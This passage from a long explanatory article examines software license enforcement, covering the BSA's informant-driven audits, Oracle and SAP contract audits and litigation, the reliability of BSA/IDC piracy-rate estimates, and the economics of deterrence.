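Critics thought the BSA targeted small businesses because they had less technical and legal help than large companies. The BSA said it concentrated on them because unlicensed use was most common there, and Autodesk told the AP that its own experience supported this. The 90 percent figure fits both explanations. Small businesses were more likely to have nobody in charge of licenses, as Kruger himself said of firms with fewer than 12 employees. That made them more likely to break the rules and less able to contest a demand.

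Licenses were also confusing. Some allowed an employee to use a program both at home and at work, while others did not. Companies often passed old computers from technical staff to colleagues and forgot to delete the expensive programs on them. An unused copy of drafting software on a receptionist's hand-me-down computer could therefore count as unlicensed. MediaLab Ventures, a Florida company, paid the BSA $125,000 after an audit classed 12 percent of its software as out of compliance. Its president said much of that software was unused.

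Barbara Rembiesa, who headed an association of software asset managers, compared the penalties to a speeding ticket on a road with no speed limit sign. Robert Holleyman, the BSA's chief executive, disputed that managing licenses was necessarily complex, and pointed out that the vast majority of software users did it successfully. Rembiesa's comparison is also too generous to companies that copied one program onto many computers, since nobody needed to read a license closely to know that was wrong. It fits better in cases involving used computers or old receipts.

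Some accused companies knew more than they admitted. Technology Decisions' *BSA secures $160,000 software piracy settlement* describes three Australian cases in which companies denied using unlicensed software until the BSA confronted them with evidence from whistleblowers. The company that paid $160,000 had at least 30 unlicensed copies. Kruger thought most complaints from BSA targets were rationalizations by people who had known they were doing wrong. But by 2007 he also believed that disputes had become more likely to involve negligence or sloppiness. He asked what problem the program was now tackling, if not the one it had tackled ten years earlier.

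If many violations were accidental, warning companies first would have been sensible. The BSA did so for a time by advertising 30-day truces in certain cities, during which companies could buy missing licenses without a penalty. It later dropped the truces because, Blank said, doing the same thing all the time "gets old".

Microsoft, the BSA's most important backer, was already softening its approach to avoid alienating customers, according to Directions on Microsoft's *License Compliance Gets New Look* (2004). An anonymous tip could force an innocent business to hire a lawyer and audit itself, and a guilty one had no chance to fix the problem before it faced a penalty. Microsoft had even started a campaign, quickly cancelled, that encouraged dealers to report customers who ordered many computers without operating systems.

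### What the BSA enforces now

The BSA now gives more prominence to technology policy. BSA (2025) opened its review of the year with its work promoting the adoption of AI. But it still pursues companies for unlicensed software. According to its *Form 990* tax return, completed in August 2025, the BSA gathered about 14,500 leads from the public and directed about 3,200 enforcement actions against companies in the year to September 2024. It received $10.2 million in settlements that year, less than a fifth of the 2006 total, and $16.2 million in membership dues. The BSA's total revenue fell from $58.1 million in 2018 to $25.9 million in the year to September 2023, according to ProPublica's *B S A Business Software Alliance*.

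One possible reason for the smaller settlements is that the BSA now puts more effort into selling licenses. *End-User Enforcement*, a BSA page for software vendors, describes "legalization of unlicensed software" as the BSA's top priority. It also promises vendors new customers and more revenue, and says that members vote on each case before the BSA takes legal action.

The BSA now tells companies that receive a letter from its compliance service to make sure all their software is licensed, through an authorized reseller if necessary, and to upload proof of purchase. This is almost the opposite of the old instruction not to buy. Once the BSA has verified the proof, it records the company as compliant. It still brings cases against companies that don't fix the problem, and it ran more than 4,000 in 2019.

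The BSA reports activity in more than 30 countries: nine in the Americas, 17 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 11 in Asia and the Pacific. According to its compliance site, more than 2,000 of its roughly 3,000 cases a year are in the Americas. Its million-dollar reward applies only to piracy in the United States and Canada, but it also advertises, in Chinese, rewards of up to one million New Taiwan dollars.

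In the year to September 2024, the BSA spent $12.6 million outside the United States. Of this, $6.8 million went to East Asia and the Pacific, although that included policy work and public relations. Its two highest-paid enforcement contractors, one an investigation firm in Thailand and the other based in Athens, each received about $807,000.

In Thailand, using unlicensed software is a crime, and the police carry out the raids. The Nation (Thailand) reported that they raided 272 companies in 2022, many of them in engineering, construction and design. In one raid, they found a supplier of measuring instruments to government agencies using eight unlicensed copies of AutoCAD, worth 1.2 million baht. The police said 80 percent of the companies they raided had no licensed software at all, a much larger violation than Hertz's 4 percent shortfall or Gaertner's lost receipts.

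The BSA helps the police choose which companies to visit. For a 2019 campaign, it helped identify nearly 10,000 companies suspected of using illegal software, according to VietnamPlus' *Thailand launches crackdown on illegal software* (2019). At the 2022 rate, raiding them all would take the police more than 36 years.

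## How do large vendors audit their own customers?

Oracle, SAP, IBM and Microsoft can inspect a large customer without a tip from an unhappy employee, because the audit clause in the customer's contract lets them. Unlike a company that turns down the BSA's request for a self-audit, a customer that refuses an audit may be breaking its contract, even if it has paid for every copy.

Contract audits can also cost much more. In a Flexera survey that CIO Dive reported on in 2025, half of organizations had faced at least one Microsoft audit in the previous three years. Respondents also named IBM, Oracle and SAP as frequent auditors, and the number of organizations that owed $10 million or more after an audit had nearly doubled in a year. The BSA recently collected about $10 million in a year from all companies combined. Flexera sells tools for managing licenses, so it benefits if companies worry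 about audits.

### From the notice to the invoice

Oracle's contract with Mars, the confectionery company, had a fairly typical audit clause. According to Mondaq's *More analysis of the Mars vs Oracle case and Oracle's possible contractual*, written by a law firm that represents Oracle's customers, Oracle could audit Mars's use of its programs once a year, at Oracle's expense. The audit had to take place during business hours and could not unreasonably interfere with Mars's business. If Mars had underpaid, Oracle would bill it at Mars's usual discount. Without such a term, a vendor can start from its list price, which large customers seldom pay for an ordinary purchase.

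An audit starts with a letter from the vendor. *Oracle Cloud class action lawsuit* (Gibbons, 2019) reports that Oracle gave the City of Denver three days' notice. The vendor then asks the customer to run small programs, called scripts, that list the software on each server, the optional features in use and the number of processors. The vendor's auditors compare the results with what the customer has bought.

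Auditors count different things for different products. SAP has sold much of its business software by named user, so a company needs a license for each person who uses it. Licensing each user would be impractical for a database behind a public website, which may serve a million anonymous visitors, so Oracle also licenses its database by processor, regardless of how many people use it.

The vendor and the customer usually bargain over the auditors' result. The vendor puts a price on the shortfall, and the customer disputes the count. The analyst firm Forrester wrote on its blog that these settlements are "often negotiating tools for vendors". A vendor may reduce the bill if the customer buys something new, such as a larger contract or a subscription.

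### One database on forty servers

The most expensive disputes concern virtual machines. Virtualization software, such as VMware's, divides a physical server into several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer. It can also join servers into a cluster and move a virtual machine between them without stopping it.

Oracle's standard contract charges for the processors on which its software is "installed and/or running". During the Mars audit, a lawyer for Oracle argued in a letter that its programs are installed on any processor where they are "available for use". VMware's software could move an Oracle database to any server in the group, so in Oracle's view Mars needed licenses for all of those servers. The letter became public when Mars sued. In *VMware Virtualization And The Oracle Audit*, Fulmer (2020), a lawyer who represents customers, called the argument absurd.

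Oracle has long listed the Enterprise Edition of its database at $47,500 per processor. It counts each core of an ordinary Intel chip as half a processor, so a server with 32 cores needs 16 licenses.

Suppose that a company runs one Oracle database in a virtual machine that can use eight cores. The virtual machine is on one of ten identical servers in a cluster, and the company has three more clusters of the same size under the same VMware management system. The list price then depends on which processors count:

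| What counts | Cores | Licenses | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cores the virtual machine can use | 8 | 4 | $190,000 |
| The server it is on | 32 | 16 | $760,000 |
| Every server in the cluster | 320 | 160 | $7,600,000 |
| Every server under the same management system | 1,280 | 640 | $30,400,000 |

If the company bought 16 licenses for the one server, it is 144 short when the whole cluster is counted. The missing licenses cost $6.84 million at list price, and Oracle's usual 22 percent support charge adds about $1.5 million a year. According to Mondaq's *Oracle's newest Java audit demand*, Oracle asks for licenses covering at least the whole cluster and sometimes every server under the same management system. IBM, by contrast, generally lets customers pay only for the capacity available to the virtual machine, as long as they run an approved measuring tool and keep its reports.

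Oracle's contract charges for processors where its software is installed or running, and a database that could move to a server is not running there yet. Oracle has a reason to count such servers anyway, because an audit captures one moment and a customer could move its database the next day. Fulmer thought a California court was highly unlikely to accept Oracle's interpretation, and knew of no case in which Oracle had sued a customer over it. An unnamed customer in Fortune's *Oracle plays hardball* (2015) accused Oracle of being deliberately vague about how to use its software legally with VMware's.

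Oracle can profit from this argument without winning in court. If the company in the example thinks Oracle has a one in five chance of winning, its expected loss is almost $1.4 million before legal fees, so a $1 million settlement that includes some new software may look safer.

### Mars and the breach notice

Mars gave Oracle 233,089 pages of documents between May 13 and September 2, 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe*. Mars refused to hand over information about servers that had no Oracle software on them, because the audit clause covered only its use of Oracle's programs. Oracle accused Mars of a material breach of contract, saying Mars had delayed unreasonably and refused to permit the review. Oracle threatened to terminate Mars's license in 30 days.

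For a company that depends on a database, losing the license is a worse threat than a bill, because moving orders, stock records and payroll to another system may take years. If the company keeps using the database after its license ends, the vendor can claim copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The infringement would also look willful, since the vendor has just told the company to stop.

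Under the contract, Oracle could end the license only for a material breach, and only after giving Mars 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix the problem. If Mars was right about the limits of the audit clause, it hadn't committed a breach, and Oracle had no grounds for termination. Mars's lawyers could then argue that Oracle was breaking the contract.

Mars sued in San Francisco that fall, asking the court to declare what the contract meant and to stop Oracle from ending the license. The two companies dropped the case on December 16, before any ruling, and Computer Weekly reported that they had settled out of court. Dave Welch of House of Brick Technologies, a consulting firm that advises Oracle's customers, thought Oracle wanted to see whether it could get more money from companies using VMware without a court evaluating its argument.

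Mars could afford consultants, lawyers and a lawsuit against Oracle. A smaller customer would need its database just as much but have less money for a dispute, so Oracle's notice would probably frighten it more.

### Paying for indirect use

SAP did get a court to accept its interpretation of a license. Diageo, the drinks company, had used SAP's software since 2004 to manage its manufacturing, stock and finances. It had paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million, according to Sookman (2017), in *SAP wins major lawsuit based on indirect use and named user license*. Diageo later built two systems on software from another company, Salesforce. Gen2 helped manage its sales and service staff, and Connect served its customers. Both exchanged data with SAP's software, but their users didn't open that software themselves.

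SAP argued that those people were using its software indirectly and that Diageo needed licenses for them. It claimed another £54,503,578 in fees, according to RPC's *Licensees beware*, about as much as Diageo had already paid. Diageo agreed that its systems exchanged data with SAP's software through a connecting program called SAP PI. But Diageo had paid for SAP PI too, and it argued that this "gatekeeper" license covered the access, as Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP, against Diageo in indirect licensing case* reported.

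On February 16, 2017, Mrs Justice O'Farrell of the High Court in London ruled for SAP against Diageo. She held that sending data to SAP's software and retrieving data from it counted as using it, even for people who had no direct access. She did not decide how much Diageo owed. *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP and Other SAP Products* (2017), by the law firm Hunton & Williams, warned that the decision might encourage SAP to audit more opportunistically.

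Sookman called the decision questionable. It was hard on Diageo, which signed its contract with SAP years before building the new systems. Diageo wouldn't have found the problem by counting its installed copies of SAP's software, because the extra users didn't have their own copies. Oracle took a similar position on Agile, its program for managing product designs: "The use of records created by Agile is use of Agile software." On that view, an engineer who works with data exported from Agile needs an Agile license.

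Good records are therefore only a partial defense against a contract audit, because a company can know exactly how many copies it has and still disagree with the vendor about what counts as use.

### Did Oracle use audits to sell cloud services?

Oracle's shareholders made the most detailed accusation that a vendor used audits as a sales tool. A Florida pension fund sued the company in August 2018, and the German firm Union Asset Management later became the lead plaintiff. The investors alleged that Oracle had inflated its cloud sales by using audits to pressure its on-premises customers. Oracle denied this, and the case ended without a trial.

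The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2021) sets out investors' allegations about a practice they said Oracle employees called "Audit, Bargain, Close". According to the investors, Oracle installed its software with some options already switched on, which could put a customer over its license limits without the customer knowing. Oracle then audited the customer, threatened a very large penalty, and offered to reduce it if the customer bought a short cloud subscription. The investors alleged that customers didn't want the subscription and often never used it, but that it cost less than the penalty.

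The investors' 2019 complaint relied on nine former Oracle employees, most of them from sales. One, a regional sales director, said at least 80 percent of Oracle's cloud revenue in the Middle East and Africa came from adding cloud subscriptions to deals over license violations. Oracle's salespeople allegedly worked with its auditors and sometimes wrote the letters the auditors sent. Gibbons adds that, according to the complaint, the auditors ended an audit once the customer bought a subscription, without checking whether the customer now had the right licenses. If that is true, the audits may not have ended the under-licensing they found.

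The investors also described the audit of Denver, using documents a CBS reporter had obtained. An Oracle sales manager allegedly warned the city in 2016 that delay could raise its penalty from about $3 million to more than $10 million. Oracle later offered Denver a choice of paying $8 million, or $6 million with a one-year cloud subscription. A customer that took the second offer would appear in Oracle's accounts as a cloud customer even if it had no use for the service.

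Saudi Telecom allegedly bought $22 million of Oracle's cloud products as part of a $120 million deal. Government rules barred it from using data centers abroad, and Oracle had none in Saudi Arabia.

The Denver account seems stronger than much of the other evidence because it drew on documents from the time. The complaint did not name the former employees, some of whom may have had grudges. Several consultants also supported the investors. One said that 28 or 29 of his 30 clients who bought Oracle's cloud products had done so only to reduce or avoid an audit penalty. But, as Oracle pointed out, consultants who help companies resist audits benefit if those companies fear Oracle.

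Oracle publicly defended its audits, saying it conducted them "in limited circumstances", like virtually every other software company, to make sure customers used its products as licensed. It said it had 400,000 customers and "no reason to resort to scare tactics". Ken Bond, its head of investor relations, told an analyst that the story was much bigger than the reality. In court, according to The Register (2019), Oracle argued that it had met its cloud projections every quarter.

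Vendors have good reason to audit customers, who can often install more software than they have paid for. A vendor that never checked would reward the customers who did so. The investors' complaint was narrower. They objected that Oracle had used audit results to sell unwanted products and then told the stock market that customers were buying them for their quality.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint in December 2019 but let the investors refile it. They did so with accounts from eleven former employees and the consultants, and on March 22, 2021 she allowed part of the case to continue. At this stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

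Freeman ruled that Oracle had no independent duty to tell investors about its sales tactics. But its executives had chosen to explain why cloud sales grew and later slowed, so leaving out the role of audits could have misled investors. Mondaq reported that she let this claim about omissions proceed against Oracle and four executives. She dismissed the investors' other theories, including a claim that Oracle had broken accounting rules.

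Oracle settled the case for $17.5 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2023, according to *In re Oracle Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. The money was for people who had bought Oracle's shares, not for the companies Oracle had audited. The court did not rule on whether a vendor may offer to drop an audit penalty in exchange for a new purchase.

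The loss of customer goodwill may have hurt Oracle more. In December 2017, analysts at JP Morgan wrote that many customers were "irate with Oracle due to auditing practices" and had already chosen Amazon, Microsoft or Google for their cloud services. One of the former employees said the tactic was becoming less effective by then, because customers had heard about it and were hiring consultants. A vendor that audits too aggressively can collect more at first but lose customers it could have audited later.

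### When the customer's own records become evidence

Vendors need audits partly because they can't see what happens on a customer's machines. Some programs report to the vendor over the internet, and a report might include the license key, an identifier for the computer, and the time of use. With cloud services, the vendor runs the software and can count the users directly. Bond told analysts that, for this reason, the move to the cloud would make arguments about audits go away.

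In 2017, Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, sued the networking company Ubiquiti, alleging that it had used counterfeit license keys. Synopsys relied on reports from its own programs. Such reports can show repeated use over months, whereas an audit script may show only what is on a computer on the day it runs. The reports are weaker evidence of who was using the computer or whether a manager had approved the use.

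VMware's 2025 lawsuit against Siemens began with a list Siemens sent it on September 9, 2024, of the products for which it wanted another year of support. VMware alleged that the list included thousands of copies for which Siemens had never bought a license. Siemens withdrew the list and sent a revised one on October 29, according to Licenseware's *Why a VMware Support List Is Not a License Position*. VMware asked for an audit, which it says Siemens refused.

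The first list doesn't prove that Siemens used unlicensed software. Licenseware, which sells license-management tools, notes that a company assembles such a list from inventories, old purchases and resellers' quotes, which may not match what the company is entitled to use. But VMware now had a document in which Siemens seemed to admit a large shortfall, and Siemens would not let VMware check the true number.

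On March 21, 2025, VMware sued Siemens and its American subsidiaries in Delaware for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract. The choice mattered because the companies' agreement sent disputes "arising out of" it to the courts of Munich. Siemens cited that clause in asking the American court to dismiss the case. VMware replied that its rights under copyright law existed independently of the contract.

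Magistrate Judge Laura Hatcher largely sided with VMware on February 10, 2026, recommending that the case stay in Delaware. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Enterprise-Wide Contracts as a Basis for Personal Jurisdiction Over Foreign Parent Companies*, she noted that the agreement also let either company seek injunctions elsewhere to protect its intellectual property. But she recommended dismissing the German parent, Siemens AG, because VMware had not alleged a fact needed to establish jurisdiction over a foreign company. That would leave the American subsidiaries as defendants.

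Hatcher's recommendation, which wasn't final, concerned where VMware could sue and whom. It didn't address whether Siemens had used unlicensed copies. District Judge Richard Andrews issued an opinion in the case on September 30, 2026, according to the Delaware federal district court's *Opinions* page.

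## Did enforcement reduce corporate piracy?

It is hard to tell from settlements whether audits made companies more honest, because the BSA could collect more in a given year if its threats were working or if more companies were breaking the rules. The usual evidence is a series of estimates that the BSA commissioned, in which the American piracy rate fell from over 30 percent in the 1990s to 15 percent in 2017. Enforcement probably caused part of that fall, especially among larger companies before 2003, but the estimates are too rough to show how much.

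### The BSA's estimates

The piracy rate is the percentage of software installed on personal computers in a given year that is unlicensed. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) has calculated it for the BSA since 2003. In the table below, the figures for the 1990s come from the AP investigation in Redmond Channel Partner, and those for 2003 to 2007 come from the fifth study by the BSA and IDC. BSA's *Shadow Market* (2012) gives the rates for 2009 and 2011, and BSA's *Software Management* (2018) gives the rest.

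| Year | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | over 30% | 96% | 43% |
| 2003 | 22% | 92% | 36% |
| 2004 | 21% | 90% | 35% |
| 2005 | 21% | 86% | 35% |
| 2006 | 21% | 82% | 35% |
| 2007 | 20% | 82% | 38% |
| 2009 | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| 2011 | 19% | 77% | 42% |
| 2013 | 18% | 74% | 43% |
| 2015 | 17% | 70% | 39% |
| 2017 | 15% | 66% | 37% |

The BSA appears to have published no estimate for any later year. The web version of BSA's *Software Management* still presents the 2017 figures.

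The BSA valued the world's unlicensed software in 2017 at $46.3 billion. That is what the copies would have cost at average prices, not what vendors lost. Earlier BSA studies called such figures losses. *Intellectual Property* (2010), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, noted experts' concern that this treated every pirated copy as a lost sale. For example, a student who copies an expensive drafting program might otherwise have gone without it.

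The world piracy rate hardly fell over the whole period. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a BSA estimate of 37 percent for 2000, the same as in 2017, although the earlier figure covered only business applications. In 2007 the rate fell in 67 countries and rose in eight, yet the world rate rose by three points. BSA (2010) reported a similar pattern for 2009, when 54 of 111 national rates fell and 19 rose.

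This happened because computer sales were growing fastest in countries with a lot of piracy. Suppose people in rich countries install 100 million programs, 20 percent of them unlicensed, and people in poorer countries install 50 million, 80 percent of them unlicensed. The combined piracy rate is 40 percent. If both piracy rates fall by two percentage points while installations in the poorer countries double to 100 million, the combined rate rises to 48 percent. The world rate is therefore a poor test of enforcement, and rates for individual countries are more useful.

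### How IDC calculates a rate

Companies don't report their unlicensed copies, so IDC estimates the number by subtraction, as BSA's *Methodology* describes. IDC multiplies the number of personal computers that received software during the year by the average number of programs installed on each, called the software load, which it gets from surveys. This gives the total number of programs installed. IDC then divides the value of the country's legal software market by an average price to get the number of legitimate programs, and treats the rest of the total as unlicensed.

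Suppose that one million computers in a country received five programs each, and that vendors sold $200 million of software at an average price of $50:

Installed: 1,000,000 × 5 = 5,000,000

Legitimate: $200,000,000 ÷ $50 = 4,000,000

Unlicensed: 5,000,000 − 4,000,000 = 1,000,000

Piracy rate: 1,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 20%

Suppose the survey was slightly wrong, and people installed 4.5 programs per computer. Vendors still sold 4 million copies, so only 500,000 were unlicensed and the piracy rate was 11 percent. If people installed 5.5 programs per computer, the rate was 27 percent.

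The same mistake matters much less where piracy is common. If vendors had sold only one million programs, the rate would be 80 percent with a software load of five, 78 percent with 4.5 and 82 percent with 5.5. China's ten-point fall between 2003 and 2006 is therefore too large for a small survey error to explain. But an error of little more than 1 percent in the software load could produce the one-point falls in the United States.

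IDC did not always survey the countries where it most needed an accurate software load. For its 2003 estimates, it interviewed people in only 15 countries, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2004). *BSA Admits Canadian Software Piracy Rates Estimated* (Geist, 2009) reported that Canada's rate, which newspapers and lobby groups had been quoting as fact, did not come from a survey of Canadians. According to the NZ Herald, IDC explained that people in mature markets with little piracy used software in predictable ways, so it could rely on past patterns. By 2017, IDC was surveying more than 22,500 users in 32 countries and estimating the other countries' figures from those it considered similar. Experts interviewed by the GAO also doubted that kind of extrapolation.

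The count of computers can also be wrong. In late 2007 IDC found that small local assemblers in China were selling many more computers than it had thought, so it raised its estimate of the Chinese market by over 25 percent. It reported a piracy rate of 82 percent for that year, the same as the year before, but believed the rate would have been closer to 80 percent under the old count.

The BSA uses these estimates to argue for stronger enforcement, so it has an interest in high numbers. In 2010 it hired two professors at the University of California, Irvine, Vijay Gurbaxani and Vidyanand Choudhary, to review the method. They judged the method rigorous and the results reliable, particularly in larger markets, but they did not check the accuracy of IDC's data.

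### Companies, homes and servers

Even if accurate, the BSA's piracy rates would not measure corporate piracy, because each country's figure combined companies and homes. The BSA acknowledged this in its study for 2007, although IDC believed that large companies had much lower rates than small businesses and households. That year, consumers made up 55 percent of the computer market in Chile, where the piracy rate was 66 percent, and 24 percent in South Africa, where the rate was 34 percent. Some of the gap in piracy rates may reflect Chile's larger share of consumers rather than more piracy by its companies.

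The BSA's evidence about companies is mixed. *Shadow Market* states that unlicensed use tends to be lower in companies than elsewhere. But in its survey, business decision makers admitted to pirating software more often than other users did. Perhaps many of them ran small firms, where piracy was more common.

The estimates also exclude software that runs on servers. They cannot show whether Oracle's audits changed how companies licensed their databases.

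The longer trend is also hard to interpret because the method changed in 2003. Until then, the BSA's studies covered only business applications. IDC's first study added operating systems, consumer software and programs made for local markets, according to Daily Research News Online's *Pirates Carry Off $29 Billion* (2004). Most American computers came with an operating system already installed, so including operating systems would lower the American piracy rate even if no company had changed its behavior, though including games might raise it.

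In *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* (2010), the economist Ivan Png tested how the change in method affected reported piracy rates. Rates fell by an average of 2.0 percentage points a year before the change and 1.1 points a year afterwards. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Png estimated that the new method inflated rates by almost 4 points on average. If that was true of the United States, the 22 percent reported for 2003 would have been about 18 percent under the old method, and the piracy rate had fallen more since the 1990s than reported. But an average across countries may not fit the United States, where preinstalled software was so common.

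Png's result also weakens the common criticism that the BSA's campaign slowed after 2003, because some of the slowdown may have come from the change in measurement.

### What the SPA's cases suggest

Case records are useful here because they are about companies. The SPA's settlements peaked at around $3.5 million a year. In 2004, Ken Wasch told the Computer History Museum workshop that his group, by then called the Software and Information Industry Association, would collect about $1.2 million that year. It had 200 cases under way, more than ever, for an average of roughly $6,000 per case. Hertz had paid about $30,000 in 1988 despite having licenses for nearly all its software.

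Wasch thought the cases were getting smaller because companies had improved. He said his group no longer heard of big American companies with significant piracy, and that a typical report now concerned a graphics department with a few unlicensed copies of Adobe programs. The group had also stopped pursuing companies that were 85 percent licensed, so it would have left Hertz alone. If it was pursuing only the worse offenders, its average settlement should have risen, which makes the drop more impressive.

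But the drop may have another cause. Microsoft left the group's anti-piracy program in 1992 and rejoined only in 2004. Meanwhile the BSA, with Microsoft's support, started pursuing American companies itself, and by 2006 it was collecting $13 million a year in North America, so the more valuable cases may have gone to the BSA instead.

Wasch also believed that some big software companies owed part of their sales in the mid-1990s to frightened corporate customers who "licensed up". He imagined a small accounting firm in Wichita buying licenses in case an employee reported it. Dan Bricklin agreed that enforcement had gotten companies used to paying for software. Neither man gave sales figures, and companies were buying many more computers in those years anyway. But a company that buys licenses because it fears an audit doesn't appear in settlement records, so the SPA's cases could understate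 how much the threat of enforcement reduced piracy.

Bob Kruger had the impression that the BSA's disputes had shifted from deliberate copying toward sloppiness, which supports the same conclusion. He gave the BSA some of the credit for the shift.

The evidence that enforcement reduced piracy is weaker after 2004. The BSA began offering rewards to American informants in 2005, and its worldwide settlements grew by half the next year. Yet the American piracy rate only fell from 21 percent in 2004 to 20 percent in 2010, a smaller drop than we would expect if stronger enforcement reduces piracy.

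Antipiracy executives at Microsoft and Autodesk replied that the BSA had kept piracy from rising. That is possible, because faster internet connections were making software easier to copy. Most companies willing to respond to a threat may also have done so by 2004, so that the remaining pirates were households, which the BSA's audits did not reach, and small businesses that didn't know they were breaking the rules. Or the estimates may have been too crude to detect a modest drop in corporate piracy.

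### Countries with stronger legal systems

Researchers have also looked for an effect of the law by comparing countries. Most of them used the BSA's piracy rates. Png concluded that the studies using those rates for the years up to 2002 had more likely explained how much legitimate software people bought per computer than how much they pirated.

The SPA's old method shows how that could happen. Wasch recalled that the SPA surveyed law-abiding American companies, found about five applications per computer, and assumed that western Europeans used about as many. Under that assumption, a country that buys fewer programs per computer gets a higher piracy rate, even if its people use their computers for fewer tasks.

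Athey and Stern (2013), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, avoided this problem by examining copies of Windows 7. Both were consulting researchers for Microsoft, which gave them anonymous data from 10 million computers that had signed up for automatic updates. They counted a copy as pirated if, for example, it used an activation key that Microsoft had issued to Dell, but the computer was not a Dell. The piracy rate was under 3 percent in Japan, around 60 percent in China, Russia and Brazil, and nearly 80 percent in Georgia. The United States had one of the lowest rates. These results broadly match the BSA's ranking of countries, so that ranking is probably not just a product of the BSA's method.

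Poor countries had more piracy, but Athey and Stern found that this had more to do with their institutions than their incomes. When they considered income alone, countries with twice the income per person had piracy rates about 10 percentage points lower. When they also included the World Bank's rule-of-law index, doubling income was associated with a piracy rate only about 4 percentage points lower, while one extra point on the index, roughly the gap between China and Malaysia, was associated with a rate about 10 percentage points lower. In a fuller model, which used a different index of institutions along with measures of broadband, patents and interest rates, the effect of income was too small to distinguish from zero.

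Moscow and Sydney had almost the same income per person, about $45,000, but 56 percent of the copies in Moscow were pirated, compared with 15 percent in Sydney.

These results suggest that legal institutions matter, but they are weak evidence that license audits in particular reduce piracy. An index of the rule of law covers much more than copyright suits, and countries that score well on it differ from others in many ways. Athey and Stern also left out companies with volume licenses, which include most large companies, so their results mainly describe households and small organizations.

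Athey and Stern directly tested one kind of enforcement, the blocking of the Pirate Bay, a website that helped people find pirated files. Britain, India and Finland blocked it at different times in 2011 and 2012. Athey and Stern compared new pirated copies of Windows in each country with those in similar countries, before and after the block, and found no meaningful drop. But the blocks only made pirated copies slightly harder to get, since users had plenty of other sources, and did not threaten users with lawsuits.

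### Other reasons for piracy to fall

Preinstalled software is probably the most important rival explanation. Wasch himself believed that less than 20 percent of the software in American companies was illegal in 2004, but added that this was partly because the main applications came with the computers. Companies paid for those programs when they bought the machines, so they couldn't forget to license them.

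Athey and Stern found that, within the same country, the piracy rate for Windows 7 was 39 percentage points lower on computers from the 20 leading manufacturers, which usually installed Windows at the factory, than on other computers. Preinstallation may not explain the whole gap, since people who planned to use a pirated copy had a reason to buy a cheaper computer without Windows. Even so, if a country's buyers switch from local assemblers to large manufacturers, its piracy rate will probably fall even if no one is audited.

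Copy protection had also returned by then. When India's piracy rate fell by two percentage points in 2007, the BSA credited product activation and the growing market share of multinational computer makers, as well as education and enforcement. Russia's rate fell by seven points that year. The police were pursuing more resellers and business users, but vendors were also selling licenses in bulk, distributors were bundling legal software with computers, and disposable income rose by 22 percent. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the national rate how much the police contributed.

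Lower prices may have persuaded some people to pay, though the evidence from Windows 7 casts doubt on this. Microsoft offered a cheap basic version in emerging markets, but a discount is less attractive to someone who can get the best version for free. Over 70 percent of the pirated copies that Athey and Stern found were Ultimate, the most expensive version.

Free software can lower the piracy rate even if no one stops using unlicensed programs, because IDC counts open-source programs as legitimate. If an office has 20 programs and 5 are unlicensed, its rate is 25 percent. If it keeps the 5 unlicensed ones and installs 5 free ones, the rate falls to 20 percent. But a company that replaces its unlicensed programs with free ones may well be doing so because it fears an audit.

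Subscriptions and cloud services seem a better explanation for the later American figures than enforcement, since customers get fewer chances to make extra copies when the vendor runs the program. The American rate fell by three points in the eight years to 2011, then by four points in the next six. In 2011, according to the BSA, cloud services made up just over 1 percent of the market for PC software. By 2017, IDC estimated that the cloud delivered 22 percent of all software functionality. These measures are not directly comparable, but cloud services had clearly grown a great deal. The piracy rates are not quite comparable either, because the 2017 survey counted cloud services that could replace installed programs, while the 2007 study left out software sold as a service.

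IDC attributed about 60 percent of the fall in the worldwide piracy rate between 2015 and 2017 to better compliance, and some of the rest to falling computer sales. But companies can become compliant by moving to a subscription or buying new computers, as well as by responding to the threat of an audit or lawsuit, so this estimate doesn't show how much of the fall was due to enforcement.

### How to test the effect of enforcement

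The AP described the BSA's new rewards as being for American informants, so Canada might serve as a comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, Canada's piracy rate fell from 36 to 28 percent, while the American rate fell by one point. These figures would suggest that the rewards did nothing, but at least some of the Canadian ones were projections, so the difference may reflect IDC's assumptions more than the behavior of Canadian companies.

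A better test would use companies' own records and vary enforcement on purpose. If the BSA had chosen the cities for its 30-day truces at random, vendors could have compared their license sales in those cities with sales elsewhere. They would have needed to track sales for a year or two to see whether companies had only bought licenses earlier than planned. Choosing whole cities makes more sense than choosing single companies, because a company that receives a letter from the BSA may tell its neighbors, who may then buy licenses too.

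Sales alone would not show how many unlicensed copies remained. Measuring that would require inspecting a random sample of companies in both groups of cities, including companies that no informant had reported. The BSA's existing cases can't substitute for this sample, because nearly all of them began with a tip or a suspicious purchase record. Companies would also need a promise that the results would not be used against them. Otherwise, those with the most unlicensed software would be the most likely to refuse.

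## Why did firms pay when so few were caught?

Most software on American computers in the 2000s was licensed, although the BSA contacted very few companies. One explanation is that the penalties were large enough to frighten even companies that would probably never have to pay them. The figures don't support this explanation for small companies, so many of them must have had other reasons to buy licenses.

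### The deterrence rule

The standard economic theory of deterrence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

A company that cares only about its average costs will therefore pay for software if

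chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught ≥ price of the licenses

Take the earlier example of an office with 20 unlicensed copies of an office suite, which avoided paying $6,000 for licenses and faced a $40,000 demand from the BSA. That demand deters the office only if its chance of getting caught is at least 15 percent:

$6,000 ÷ $40,000 = 15%

If the office instead expects a court to award $150,000, the maximum for one work, a 4 percent chance is enough.

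These are the chances of getting caught at any time while the office uses the copies. If it uses them for four years, a chance of about 4 percent a year is enough to reach 15 percent, and about 1 percent a year is enough to reach 4 percent.

### The chance of getting caught

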